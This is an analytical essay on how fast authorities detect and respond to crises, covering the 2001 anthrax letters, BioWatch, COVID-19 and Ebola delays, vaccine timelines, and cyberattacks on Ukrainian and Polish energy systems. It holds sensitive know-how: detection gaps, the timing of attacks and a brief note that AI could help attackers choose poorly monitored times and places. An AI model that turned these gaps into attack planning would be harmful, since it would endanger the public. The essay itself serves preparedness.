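Officials had not expected a sealed envelope to infect the people who sorted it. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Postal Service waited for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to confirm a case before closing the mail centre and sending its staff for treatment. The CDC confirmed one on 21 October, six days after the letter was opened, and the mail centre closed and staff began antibiotics the same day.

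An order six days earlier, on 15 October, would probably still have come too late to keep all four mail workers well. They all fell ill on 16 October, the day after the letter was opened, and when the drugs did arrive, staff needed two days to see the 3,110 employees and visitors who came for them. But a warning could have brought the two men who died, on 21 and 22 October, to hospital days earlier. Many patients who start antibiotics soon after their first symptoms never become critically ill.

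Two New Jersey postal workers developed skin anthrax on 26 and 28 September, almost two weeks before the senators' letters were posted. Their illness could have shown that letters endangered the people handling them, but laboratories did not diagnose either case until 18 October. Most of the delay came from interpreting unfamiliar signs, since officials acted within a day when the evidence was plain. *California Healthline's U.S. Postal Service Underestimated Risks of Anthrax Attacks, GAO Finds* reports the auditors' main lesson, that agencies facing an uncertain danger should choose the course that risks the least harm.

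### A release over a whole city

Lawrence Wein, David Craft and Edward Kaplan modelled a much larger attack in *Emergency response to an anthrax attack* (2003). The model first estimates how many people become infected and how quickly they fall ill. It then follows them through two queues, one for antibiotics and one for hospital care. Deaths depend on how many people fall ill while waiting for antibiotics and how many of the sick die while waiting for hospital care.

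CIDRAP News' *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (2003) describes a scenario in which an anthrax release infects 1.49 million people in an urban area of 10.8 million. The response begins 48 hours after the release and treats everyone equally, regardless of age or symptoms. About 123,400 people die, or 8.3% of those infected.

| Change to the response | Deaths |
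|---|---|
| None | 123,400 |
| Treat people with symptoms first | about 118,000 |
| No waiting for antibiotics | a little over 62,000 |
| 2,800 extra hospital carers, sickest and oldest first | about 62,000 |
| 8,500 extra hospital carers, sickest and oldest first | about 12,000 |
| No waiting for hospital care, patients sorted by age or symptoms | under 300 |

To end the wait for antibiotics, the city would need 7.5 times as many people to hand them out, or would have to distribute them before any attack. Ending the wait for hospital care would take 75 times as many trained staff. The last figure in the table also looks too optimistic, because it assumes that prompt hospital care saves nearly everyone. In 2001, there was no queue for care, yet five of the eleven patients with inhaled anthrax died, although some of them probably started treatment late. The gain from faster antibiotics depends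 less on the assumption about hospital care.

Wein and his colleagues found that air sensors would bring "only second-order improvements". The response in their model already starts after two days, so faster detection could save little time.

Hupert, Wattson and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Hospital Surge after a Large-Scale Anthrax Attack*, estimated separately the effects of starting antibiotic distribution late and of distributing slowly. They based their estimates of how soon people fall ill on a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, with a median of 9.5 or 11 days depending on the analysis. They estimated that if distribution starts two days after exposure and takes two more, 86–87% of exposed people would stay well. Each further day's delay in starting would put another 5.2–6.5% of exposed people in hospital on average, and each extra day of distribution would add 2.4–2.9%.

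Starting distribution a day late does about twice as much harm as taking a day longer to complete it, because a late start delays everyone by a full day, while slower distribution delays the average person by only half a day. Among the 1.49 million people infected in the city Wein modelled, each day's delay in starting would put about 77,000 to 97,000 more people in hospital.

At that rate, a two-day distribution would still protect half the exposed people if it started seven and a half to nine days after the release. This is the decision deadline if "most of the harm" means more than half. It is a poor target for a health department, though, because waiting that long would allow hundreds of thousands of avoidable illnesses.

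The time could also be shorter. Six postal workers fell ill in 2001, an average of 4.5 days after exposure. That average is probably too low for exposed people in general, because antibiotics would have prevented some of the slower cases.

### How soon anyone would know

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run an air-monitoring programme called BioWatch since 2003. It covers more than 30 metropolitan areas, home to about a third of the US population. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes over 600 air samplers, from which local staff take filters to a laboratory every day.

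A confirmed result takes 8 to 12 hours from the collection of the filter, according to DHS's *BioWatch* (2026). Collection and transport take 2 to 4 of those hours, and laboratory analysis takes at least 6 to 8. But spores released just after a collection would stay on the filter for nearly a day before the next collection. The delay between release and a confirmed result is therefore 8 to 36 hours, with an average of about 22.

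Without air monitoring, a release can be detected only after people fall ill, and the first symptoms resemble flu. DHS expects this to delay recognition by several days to weeks, and in 2001 the delay was twelve days. A large release would be harder to miss. On the Sverdlovsk estimates, about 12,000 of 1.49 million infected people would be ill after two days, and doctors would surely notice that many patients sooner than the nine scattered ones in 2001.

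The gain from air monitoring depends on how late doctors would otherwise have raised the alarm, which may explain why estimates of its value differ. DHS cites studies suggesting that BioWatch could cut casualties by a third and potentially halve deaths, but it has an interest in defending the programme, which costs about $89 million a year. According to *Modeling the Logistics of Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism*, better surveillance saves many lives only if the community can hand out antibiotics fast enough.

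DHS has tried several times to replace the system. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that DHS paused one attempt, BD21, pending an assessment. DHS says no available technology gives a faster result with the same accuracy. In 2026 the programme is part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and in July DHS offered $35 million for field operations over the next year. Its plans include shortening the time to detection.

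### Reaching everyone in 48 hours

The CDC started the Cities Readiness Initiative in 2004 to prepare large cities to hand out medicines. CDC's *Cities Readiness Initiative* sets a target of reaching the entire identified population within 48 hours of the decision to do so. Because the 48 hours start at the decision rather than at the release, a city could meet the target and still be too late. The target is still used, for example in Florida, according to the Florida Department of Health's *Cities Readiness Initiative*.

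Transport takes up part of the 48 hours. The government promises to get antibiotics from its national stockpile to any local airport within 12 hours, but CISAC's *Unready for Anthrax*, an article by Wein and his colleagues, warns that cities vary widely in how well they can move the drugs on from there. If the drugs take the full 12 hours, a city of 10.8 million has 36 hours left and must serve 300,000 people an hour. If each worker serves one person every three minutes, or 20 an hour, the city would need 15,000 workers at any one time. It would need fewer if one person collected the drugs for a whole household.

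The evidence that cities could meet the 48-hour target is thin. An evaluation reported by Infection Control Today found that preparedness had improved after about $300 million in spending. Health departments had developed methods that need fewer medically trained staff, such as drive-through distribution in car parks. But better plans don't show how long it would take to supply a whole city, and no American city has had to do so in a real emergency. In 2001, about 32,000 people across the country started antibiotics over several weeks. Wein's city would have to supply more than 300 times as many in two days.

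New York's experience is encouraging, though on a smaller scale. *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work* (Blank, Moskin and Zucker, 2003) credits planning that began in 1999 for the city's rapid response at six sites in 2001. Staff saved time by asking only the medical questions that affected the prescription and by setting up a separate work station for each step.

People also have to take the drugs. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002), in *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, surveyed staff at a mail centre that had handled contaminated post. Of the 94 who obtained antibiotics, 68 started taking them and 21 of those stopped, so only half were still taking them. Some doubted that they had been exposed, partly because the first tests of the building were negative.

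Hupert and colleagues assumed that antibiotics are 90% effective, including the effect of missed doses, and found that protection varies roughly in proportion to that figure. If only half the population took its pills, even on-time distribution would protect fewer than half of those exposed. People would probably comply better after a confirmed attack on their city.

### Where the hours go

To finish within four days of the release, as in Hupert's main case, a city that needs 48 hours for distribution must decide by hour 48. Air monitoring takes 8 to 36 hours, which leaves officials 12 to 40 hours to decide. The table assumes they take six hours.

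| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Spores wait on the filter for the daily collection | 12 on average |
| Collection, transport and laboratory test | about 10 |
| Officials decide | 6 (assumed) |
| Drugs reach the local airport | up to 12 |
| The city hands them out | 36 |
| **Total** | **76** |

Distribution, including transport, takes 48 of the 76 hours. Software that made the decision instantly would save at most six hours. Even if officials took all 26 hours available to them in the average case, distribution would still take up half of the total time.

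Six hours may be optimistic, because a BioWatch alarm means only that genetic material from a dangerous organism is on a filter. DHS stresses that this does not prove an attack or even a risk to health. Officials first hold planned calls to share information and agree on the next steps, and they could take far longer than six hours if they hesitated as the Postal Service did. Treating people after a false alarm would cause side effects and disrupt the city, so it helps to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to start treatment.

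DHS says that collecting filters more often is the easiest way to speed up detection. Two collections a day would bring the alarm forward by six hours on average. Finishing the distribution 12 hours sooner would also save the average resident six hours, since people receive their drugs throughout the period, but it would take 50% more workers. Wein and his colleagues favour handing out antibiotics before any attack, which would remove nearly all of the 48 hours. If the side effects and cost rule that out, they recommend a large corps of volunteers to distribute the drugs afterwards.

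## COVID-19 and the speed of response to contagious outbreaks

Unlike anthrax, a contagious disease keeps spreading from person to person until something stops it, and each doubling of cases makes the outbreak harder to contain. Governments still had weeks to decide how to respond to COVID-19. About three months passed between the first known case and firm measures in the United States, and detecting the disease took only the first part of that time.

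### From the first case to the first restrictions

Most of the dates below come from the World Health Organization's log of the early outbreak (WHO, 2020), which the agency kept updating into the following year. The date of the first known case comes from Xu's *Timeline* (2020), and the American and British dates from *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, a modelling study of 25 countries.

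| Date | Event | Days since previous event | What mainly took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2019 | First known case | | |
| 31 December | WHO picks up a public notice from Wuhan about pneumonia cases | 23 | Detection |
| 11 January 2020 | WHO has the virus's genetic sequence from China | 11 | Detection |
| 21 January | WHO's regional office says the virus clearly spreads between people | 10 | Detection, partly decision |
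| 23 January | China closes off Wuhan | 2 | Decision |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 7 | Decision |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency | 43 | Decision, partly execution |
| 20 March | Britain starts closing schools and public facilities | 7 | Decision |

From outside China, some of the slow decision-making inside the country looked like slow detection. On 14 January WHO relayed the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. The same day, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*, Chinese health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. The premier and the president issued their first instructions six days later, on 20 January.

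WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split evenly on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Several of its 15 members thought they had too little information, and the rules allowed no intermediate level of warning. When the committee agreed a week later that it was an emergency, WHO (2020) had counted 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide, nearly all in China.

The longest delay was between the alarm and government action. On 4 February, when there were only 176 cases outside China, WHO's director-general told governments that they had a "window of opportunity". The United States waited 43 days after the emergency declaration to act, and Britain waited 50. A shortage of supplies explains part of the delay. A WHO mission to China warned on 24 February that much of the world was not ready "in mindset and materially" to copy China's measures. The study of 25 countries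 found that the average number of people each patient infected began a sustained fall after 13 March in the United States and after 20 March in Britain, so the execution time was probably days once the governments acted.

### What a week costs

If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. Acting a week earlier would therefore prevent about 80% of them.

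In May 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how earlier action would have changed the first American wave. They fitted a model to each county's reported cases and to data on people's movements, then reran it with the same measures starting earlier. Starting a week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths (range 46% to 62%). These figures appear in the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), which loosely describes the measures as starting one to two weeks earlier.

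The Johns Hopkins review of the same preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, points out that the model groups all the measures together, so it can't show which ones mattered. The results apply mainly to densely populated cities, and the model assumes that people would have been just as willing to stay at home a week earlier, when far fewer of them had seen anyone die.

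Two models estimate how the timing of interventions affected England's first wave, which killed an estimated 48,600 people. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* changed only the date of the national lockdown. In its model, 25,600 people would have died if the lockdown had started a week earlier, and 132,800 if it had started a week later. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also changed the date of the voluntary distancing that came before the lockdown. It found that cases would have been 74% lower if both had started one week earlier and 93% lower if both had started two weeks earlier. The full lockdown could also have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

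Turning the formula round gives the doubling time that each result implies:

| Model | Change in timing | Effect | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all measures | 1 week earlier | 55% fewer deaths | 6.1 days |
| England, lockdown only | 1 week earlier | 47% fewer deaths | 7.6 days |
| England, lockdown only | 1 week later | 2.7 times as many deaths | 4.8 days |
| England, all measures | 1 week earlier | 74% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
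| England, all measures | 2 weeks earlier | 93% fewer cases | 3.6 days |

The formula works best when the timing of the whole response changes. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, likewise states that if the entire response comes one doubling time later, cases, hospital admissions and deaths all double. Changing only the lockdown date has a smaller effect because people had already begun to keep their distance, which slowed growth before the order came. The factor of five is therefore closer to the effect of a week in which nobody reacts at all than to the effect of locking down a week later.

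These results also give a decision deadline. In the American model, acting one week earlier would have prevented slightly more than half of the deaths. Counting from 13 March, the deadline for preventing most of them was about 6 March, 36 days after WHO had declared an emergency. In England it was a little more than a week before the lockdown. Both countries had at least five weeks to decide, so they needed a willingness to impose disruptive measures while few cases were visible, rather than a faster way of making decisions.

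The models cover only the first wave, and some of the deaths counted as prevented might have happened later. According to the English study that changed only the lockdown date, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

### A target of 7, 1 and 7 days

Health agencies have since adopted a standard called 7-1-7 for measuring their own delays. Under this standard, they should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day and complete seven early actions within another 7 days. These are to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control, start measures in the community, inform the public and set up coordination. Meeting the target means the response is under way, which can be long before the outbreak is over.

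*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) scored 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against that target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* did the same for 58 events in Cambodia between January 2023 and July 2025.

| Share of events that met the target | Five countries, 41 events | Cambodia, 58 events |
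|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 62% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 88% |
| Early actions complete within 7 days | 49% | 86% |
| All three | 27% | 48% |

Reporting the outbreak was the quickest step in both studies, taking a median of zero days. In the five countries, detection took anywhere from less than a day to 157 days. The most common obstacle was that health workers did not suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 problems with detection. The most common reason for a late response was slow access to money and other resources.

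The stage with the most problems differs between countries. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from 2024 and 2025. There were problems with detection in 530 of them, about twice as many as with the response, mainly because patients sought care late. In Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* found problems with the early response in 82% of 134 events and with detection in 57%.

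Governments largely scored themselves in these studies, and officials chose the events in the five-country study, so the figures are only a rough guide to how outbreaks usually go. The target may also not be strict enough. An outbreak that meets all three parts can still grow for 15 days before the early actions are complete. If cases double every three days, that is five doublings, or 32 times as many cases.

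### One Ebola outbreak in two countries

In 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and patients are usually not infectious until they have symptoms, so health workers can stop it by isolating the sick and monitoring their contacts.

*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uganda met the whole 7-1-7 target. An infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May, a community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, and officials completed the last early action on 16 May. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of which came from spread inside the country. In a different Ebola outbreak in 2022, Uganda took 46 days to detect the outbreak and nine to respond, and had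 142 confirmed cases and 55 deaths, according to Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit that helped develop the target.

Ugandan officials and their partners scored the 2026 response themselves. They also measured time from when the virus entered Uganda, and they had informal warning of suspected cases across the border. But after nearly two decades of Ebola outbreaks, Uganda had trained teams and emergency stocks ready to send out, and it appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the first case.

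In Congo, the first patient known at the time, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. WHO received an alert about an unknown illness 11 days later, on 5 May, and a laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, 21 days after the health worker fell ill (WHO, 2026). The outbreak probably began much earlier. The Red Cross reported widespread fear in the area since 30 March after a series of deaths, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). Avian Flu Diary (2026), a blog, cites research that found early signals from the beginning of March.

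In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), Mooring, Koval and colleagues at the CDC simulated outbreaks and kept those that matched the number of deaths by 24 May. If there had been 50 deaths by then, the virus probably first infected a person around 19 February, 85 days before confirmation. Genetic evidence also suggests a February start.

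The outbreak stayed hidden partly because health workers mistook early cases for malaria and typhus, and because fighting in the region made it hard to move samples and staff. The first 20 samples also tested negative because the standard test detects a different Ebola virus.

In the simulations, doubling the assumed number of deaths moves the start date back by 10 or 11 days, which suggests a doubling time of about that length. At that rate, the outbreak would have doubled more than four times in the 46 days between the Red Cross's earliest date and confirmation, so officials who had recognised it on 30 March would have faced an outbreak about a twentieth of the size. Mooring and colleagues also show that a late response makes an outbreak harder to contain. If health workers isolated 70% of patients from 24 May, the outbreak reached 10,000 cases within three months in 6% of simulations with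 50 deaths by that date, and in 42% of those with 200 deaths.

WHO decided quickly this time, declaring an international emergency within about two days of the laboratory result, compared with 30 days after the first alert about COVID-19. The response then took months to scale up. Global Issues' *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (2026) reports that Congo went from one laboratory to 19 and from fewer than 10 treatment beds to more than 1,300. Contact tracing rose from 9% in the first week to 84% by 18 August. At its early pace, the outbreak could have doubled about nine times in those three months, although control measures slowed it. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

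### Vaccines in 100 days

Vaccines have a much longer execution time than isolation. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genetic sequence, but testing, approval, manufacture and distribution take far longer. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between 11 January 2020, when WHO had the sequence, and 2 December, when Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine.

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make safe, effective and accessible vaccines, treatments and tests available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. In January 2026, before the Ebola outbreak, IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission, warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) that the world's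 readiness was becoming more fragile.

On 25 August 2026, day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, there was still no approved vaccine against the virus. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, CEPI said it was pursuing at least two new vaccines and needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep the work on schedule. It also said that surveillance and contact tracing in Congo were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign. Health workers were using Ervebo, a vaccine against a related Ebola virus, although WHO (2026) did not know whether it protected people against Bundibugyo.

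Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy head, calls the outbreak a stress test of the mission rather than a failure, and argues in CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that speed in an emergency depends on work done beforehand. The outbreak supports her argument, since developers had no approved vaccine for this virus to start from. But the work beforehand has to cover the right virus, and someone has to track whether it is happening. The secretariat's mandate ends in February 2027, and IPPS writes in its *100 Days Mission clock* that a successor will take over the tracking, but does not yet name it.

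Even a vaccine developed within 100 days would come too late for the fastest-spreading diseases. An infection that started with one case and doubled every three days without hindrance would reach half the world's population in 3 × log₂(4 billion), or about 96 days. If officials recognised it at 1,000 cases, 30 of those days would already have passed. Real epidemics slow down earlier, because people become cautious and the world's population doesn't mix evenly, but restrictions still have to come first, to slow the spread while vaccines are made.

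### What a deliberate release would change

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that attackers could remove even that time. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) considers a release in several airports at once, possibly of more than one virus, and compares it with the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced in South Africa. Such a release would spread even faster, which is why Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that vaccines in 100 days would be "much too slow".

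The growth formula suggests that extra starting points have a modest effect on timing. Ten times as many first infections bring every deadline forward by 3.3 doubling times, or ten days if cases double every three days. The bigger problem is that officials can no longer contain the outbreak where it began. China could close off Wuhan, and Uganda knew which border to watch. With outbreaks in a dozen cities, response teams and laboratories would have to divide their efforts, and if several viruses were spreading, each virus would need its own test and vaccine.

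Isolating patients may not be enough to stop a disease that spreads before people feel ill. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 others on average, about the figure Mooring and colleagues used for Ebola. To shrink the outbreak, health workers have to bring that number below one. If 40% of infections happen before the first symptom, isolating every patient the moment they feel ill still leaves each one infecting one other person on average. Above 40%, isolation alone fails however quickly anyone decides. Esvelt expects even the best contact tracing to fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. That leaves measures that apply to healthy people too, such as keeping a distance or wearing masks, which are much harder to justify on weak evidence.

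Using AI to plan a release would not change a virus's doubling time. It could make attacks more likely, or help attackers choose a time and place where detection is slow. The time needed to prepare such an attack is separate from the doubling time and depends on physical work.

Several of Esvelt's assumptions are disputable. The Omicron comparison probably overstates the speed, because Omicron arrived when many people were vaccinated and most governments no longer wanted strict lockdowns. A new and deadly virus would frighten people into staying at home. CEPI is also more confident in fast vaccines than Esvelt, who wants governments to invest in them but objects mainly to relying on them.

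The number of possible attackers is harder to estimate. Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people had the skills to follow the simplest laboratory instructions for assembling a virus, and expected tens of thousands to be able to cause a pandemic within a decade. This assumes that written instructions largely replace hands-on experience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which he cites as an example, had a trained virologist and plenty of money, but its biological programme never started an epidemic. Esvelt replies that the methods have become far easier since the 1990s. He also conceded in 2022 that nobody had yet identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, and that the catastrophe he describes was not "even especially likely".

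### Detecting an outbreak without waiting for patients

Esvelt proposes that laboratories sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and arriving aircraft every day. Software would then look for fragments that become more common at an exponential rate at one site, or that appear at several sites. Detection would not depend on anyone feeling ill or on a doctor suspecting the right disease. He estimates that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network could cost as little as tens of millions.

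A test for one known virus is much more sensitive than a method that reads everything in a sample, but it detects only what it was designed to find. The negative results in Congo show the risk, because the broader method would not have depended on choosing the right Ebola virus in advance. Monitoring airport wastewater might still have missed that outbreak, which began in a remote mining area where few people fly. Such monitoring is much better suited to a respiratory virus carried by travellers.

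Esvelt says that untargeted sequencing can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially. Its usefulness depends on how many people have to catch the virus before sequencing detects it. In a city of 10 million people where infections start from one and double every three days, half the population would have caught the virus after about 70 days. An alarm when 1% are infected would come around day 50 and leave about 20 days, while an alarm at 0.1% would come around day 40 and leave about 30. Making the system ten times as sensitive therefore gains about ten days, and a network that pools results from many airports might gain more.

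Esvelt's figures deserve some caution because he co-founded SecureBio, and his laboratory and affiliated non-profit organisations develop early-warning systems of this kind. Officials would also find it harder to act on an alarm based on a few unfamiliar fragments than on a hospital full of patients. In 2020 governments had the full sequence of the virus by mid-January, but the United States declared its national emergency 62 days after WHO received the sequence. A warning ten days earlier would help little if officials still waited for sick people to confirm it.

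Esvelt therefore wants much of the response in place before any alarm. He proposes stockpiling comfortable, reliable respirators for the more than 30 million Americans, about 10% of the population, who keep food, water, power, policing and health care running. Such respirators did not yet exist when he wrote. With them in stock, the execution time would fall from the months needed to make a vaccine to the days needed to deliver respirators, which could fit within the 20 or 30 days available after an early alarm.

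## Attacks and failures in power grids and pipelines

Governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19, but power grid operators may have only seconds. Grid equipment disconnects itself within a fraction of a second, and a national grid can collapse in under half a minute. But attackers often spend months inside a company's network before they switch anything off, and replacing a destroyed transformer can take years.

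### Protection without a decision

The fastest responses come from protective relays. A relay measures the current or voltage in a line, transformer or generator and compares it with a set limit. If the reading crosses the limit, the relay triggers a circuit breaker, which disconnects the equipment. This usually takes about a tenth of a second, roughly half the time a person needs to react to a flashing light. Engineers make the decision to disconnect in advance, when they set the limit.

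Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment under rules set beforehand, just as a security system can isolate an infected computer under a rule that managers have already approved. This approach suits electrical faults because few harmless events look like a short circuit, and operators can reconnect the equipment afterwards. But each relay protects only its own equipment. If many relays disconnect generators at about the same time, the rest of the grid can fail, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

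### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. It was not an attack, but it gives a precise measurement of how fast a grid can collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate and published their findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* goes through the 472-page report in detail.

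The problem was high voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, the part of the electricity flow that does no useful work but affects the voltage. Power stations can absorb it too, but many Spanish wind and solar plants did so only in proportion to their output, so the voltage rose whenever their output fell. Relays then disconnected generators to protect them from the high voltage. This removed more absorption and raised the voltage further.

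| Time | Event | Seconds from the first major disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in the grid | 57 before |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts (MW) of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions | 20 to 21 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid | 22 |
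| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | 27 |

Operators had 79 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the loss of step. They had already connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity, but could only switch on the rest by hand. If a reactor takes effect two minutes after someone decides to use it, the decision deadline was 12:31:19 at the latest, 41 seconds before the voltage started to rise.

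By then, the operators had been busy for half an hour with power swings across the grid, which lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. They stopped the swings within minutes by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Some reactors were off because the voltage had dropped too low during the swings. The operators' response helped create a second problem that they had no time to deal with.

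Automatic defences did not prevent the blackout either. Both countries had systems that cut off some customers when generation falls short, and these worked as designed. But a shortfall was not the main problem, and cutting off customers may have made things worse, because it lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that even significantly higher inertia, the rotating mass of large generators that slows down changes in a grid, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step.

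The decisions that could have prevented the blackout came much earlier. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV), while most of Europe sets the limit at 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was 5 kV at most. A 420 kV limit would have left at least 15 kV. According to UKERC, Spain's grid operator had also noticed that wind and solar plants were not required to control voltage, and was waiting for a regulator to approve new rules.

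The first substation regained power at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, with electricity from France, according to the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2025). Portugal's grid was fully running again at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after the collapse. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand.

People could still shorten the blackout during those hours, but phone failures at local network companies and power stations slowed them down. Some power stations also had difficulty starting without outside electricity, and attempts to rebuild the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, which then had to wait for their neighbours.

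### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017) reconstruct the timing in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*. The attackers first got into the companies' office computers in March, nine months earlier. They opened the first circuit breaker at 15:30, attacked a second company a minute later and a third at about 16:00.

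The operators noticed straight away because they could see someone else opening breakers on their screens, but they could not stop it. The first response that Whitehead and colleagues record came at 16:10, when staff at one company disabled the account the attackers were using. The attackers carried on with another account. The staff had taken between 10 and 40 minutes to respond, depending on which company it was.

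The attack lasted about an hour and affected more than 50 substations. If the attackers worked at a steady pace, half the substations were offline by about 16:00, before anyone had responded. One company shut off remote access, but only in time to save one substation. Staff were watching the attack as it happened, so they could have done much better if they had rehearsed this step and had permission to take it.

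The companies restored power by sending technicians to the substations to work the switches by hand, which took up to six hours. The attackers had tried to slow the recovery by damaging equipment and flooding call centres with fake calls. When CISA's predecessor published its account two months later, the companies were still running their networks with restrictions. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training institute, rates the effect on Ukraine's whole power system as low because few customers lost power and the outage was short.

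The attackers worked by hand in 2015, but a year later they used software built to open breakers, and the outage was shorter. A substation serving part of the Kyiv region lost power at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, and the operator switched to manual control and began restoring supply within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018) of the industrial security firm Dragos. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that power was back after just over an hour. The software reached fewer systems than the attackers intended.

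The attackers also tried to disable the protective relays, but failed because of errors in their code. Dragos thinks the blackout was only a first step. Restoring power with the relays disabled could have damaged equipment, and Slowik estimates that the outage might then have lasted months, though he adds that other safeguards might have prevented the damage. If he is right about the plan, it depended on the operators restoring power quickly. An operator who suspects an attack may therefore do better to spend another half hour checking the relays before restoring power.

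### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks on the farms and the larger plant. The attackers damaged the equipment that let grid operators monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

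The larger plant heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attackers released a data-wiping program there, and it had started on more than 100 machines when the plant's security software stopped it. The software watches decoy files and blocks any program that starts changing them. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly altered version, which also failed. A person could not have cleared more than 100 machines in time, so this is good evidence for automatic containment. The software needed only a simple rule, because legitimate programs don't need to change decoy files.

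The second plant serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska did not describe the attack on it until August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. The Hacker News (2026) reports that staff began the recovery at about 07:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Investigators then spent more than three months working out how the attackers had got in. Staff restarted the plant without that answer, taking the risk that the attackers would shut it down again.

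### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, was the company's own decision. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told a US Senate committee in June 2021 that an employee had found a ransom note shortly before 5:00 am on 7 May. He said staff began to shut the pipeline down at 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped.

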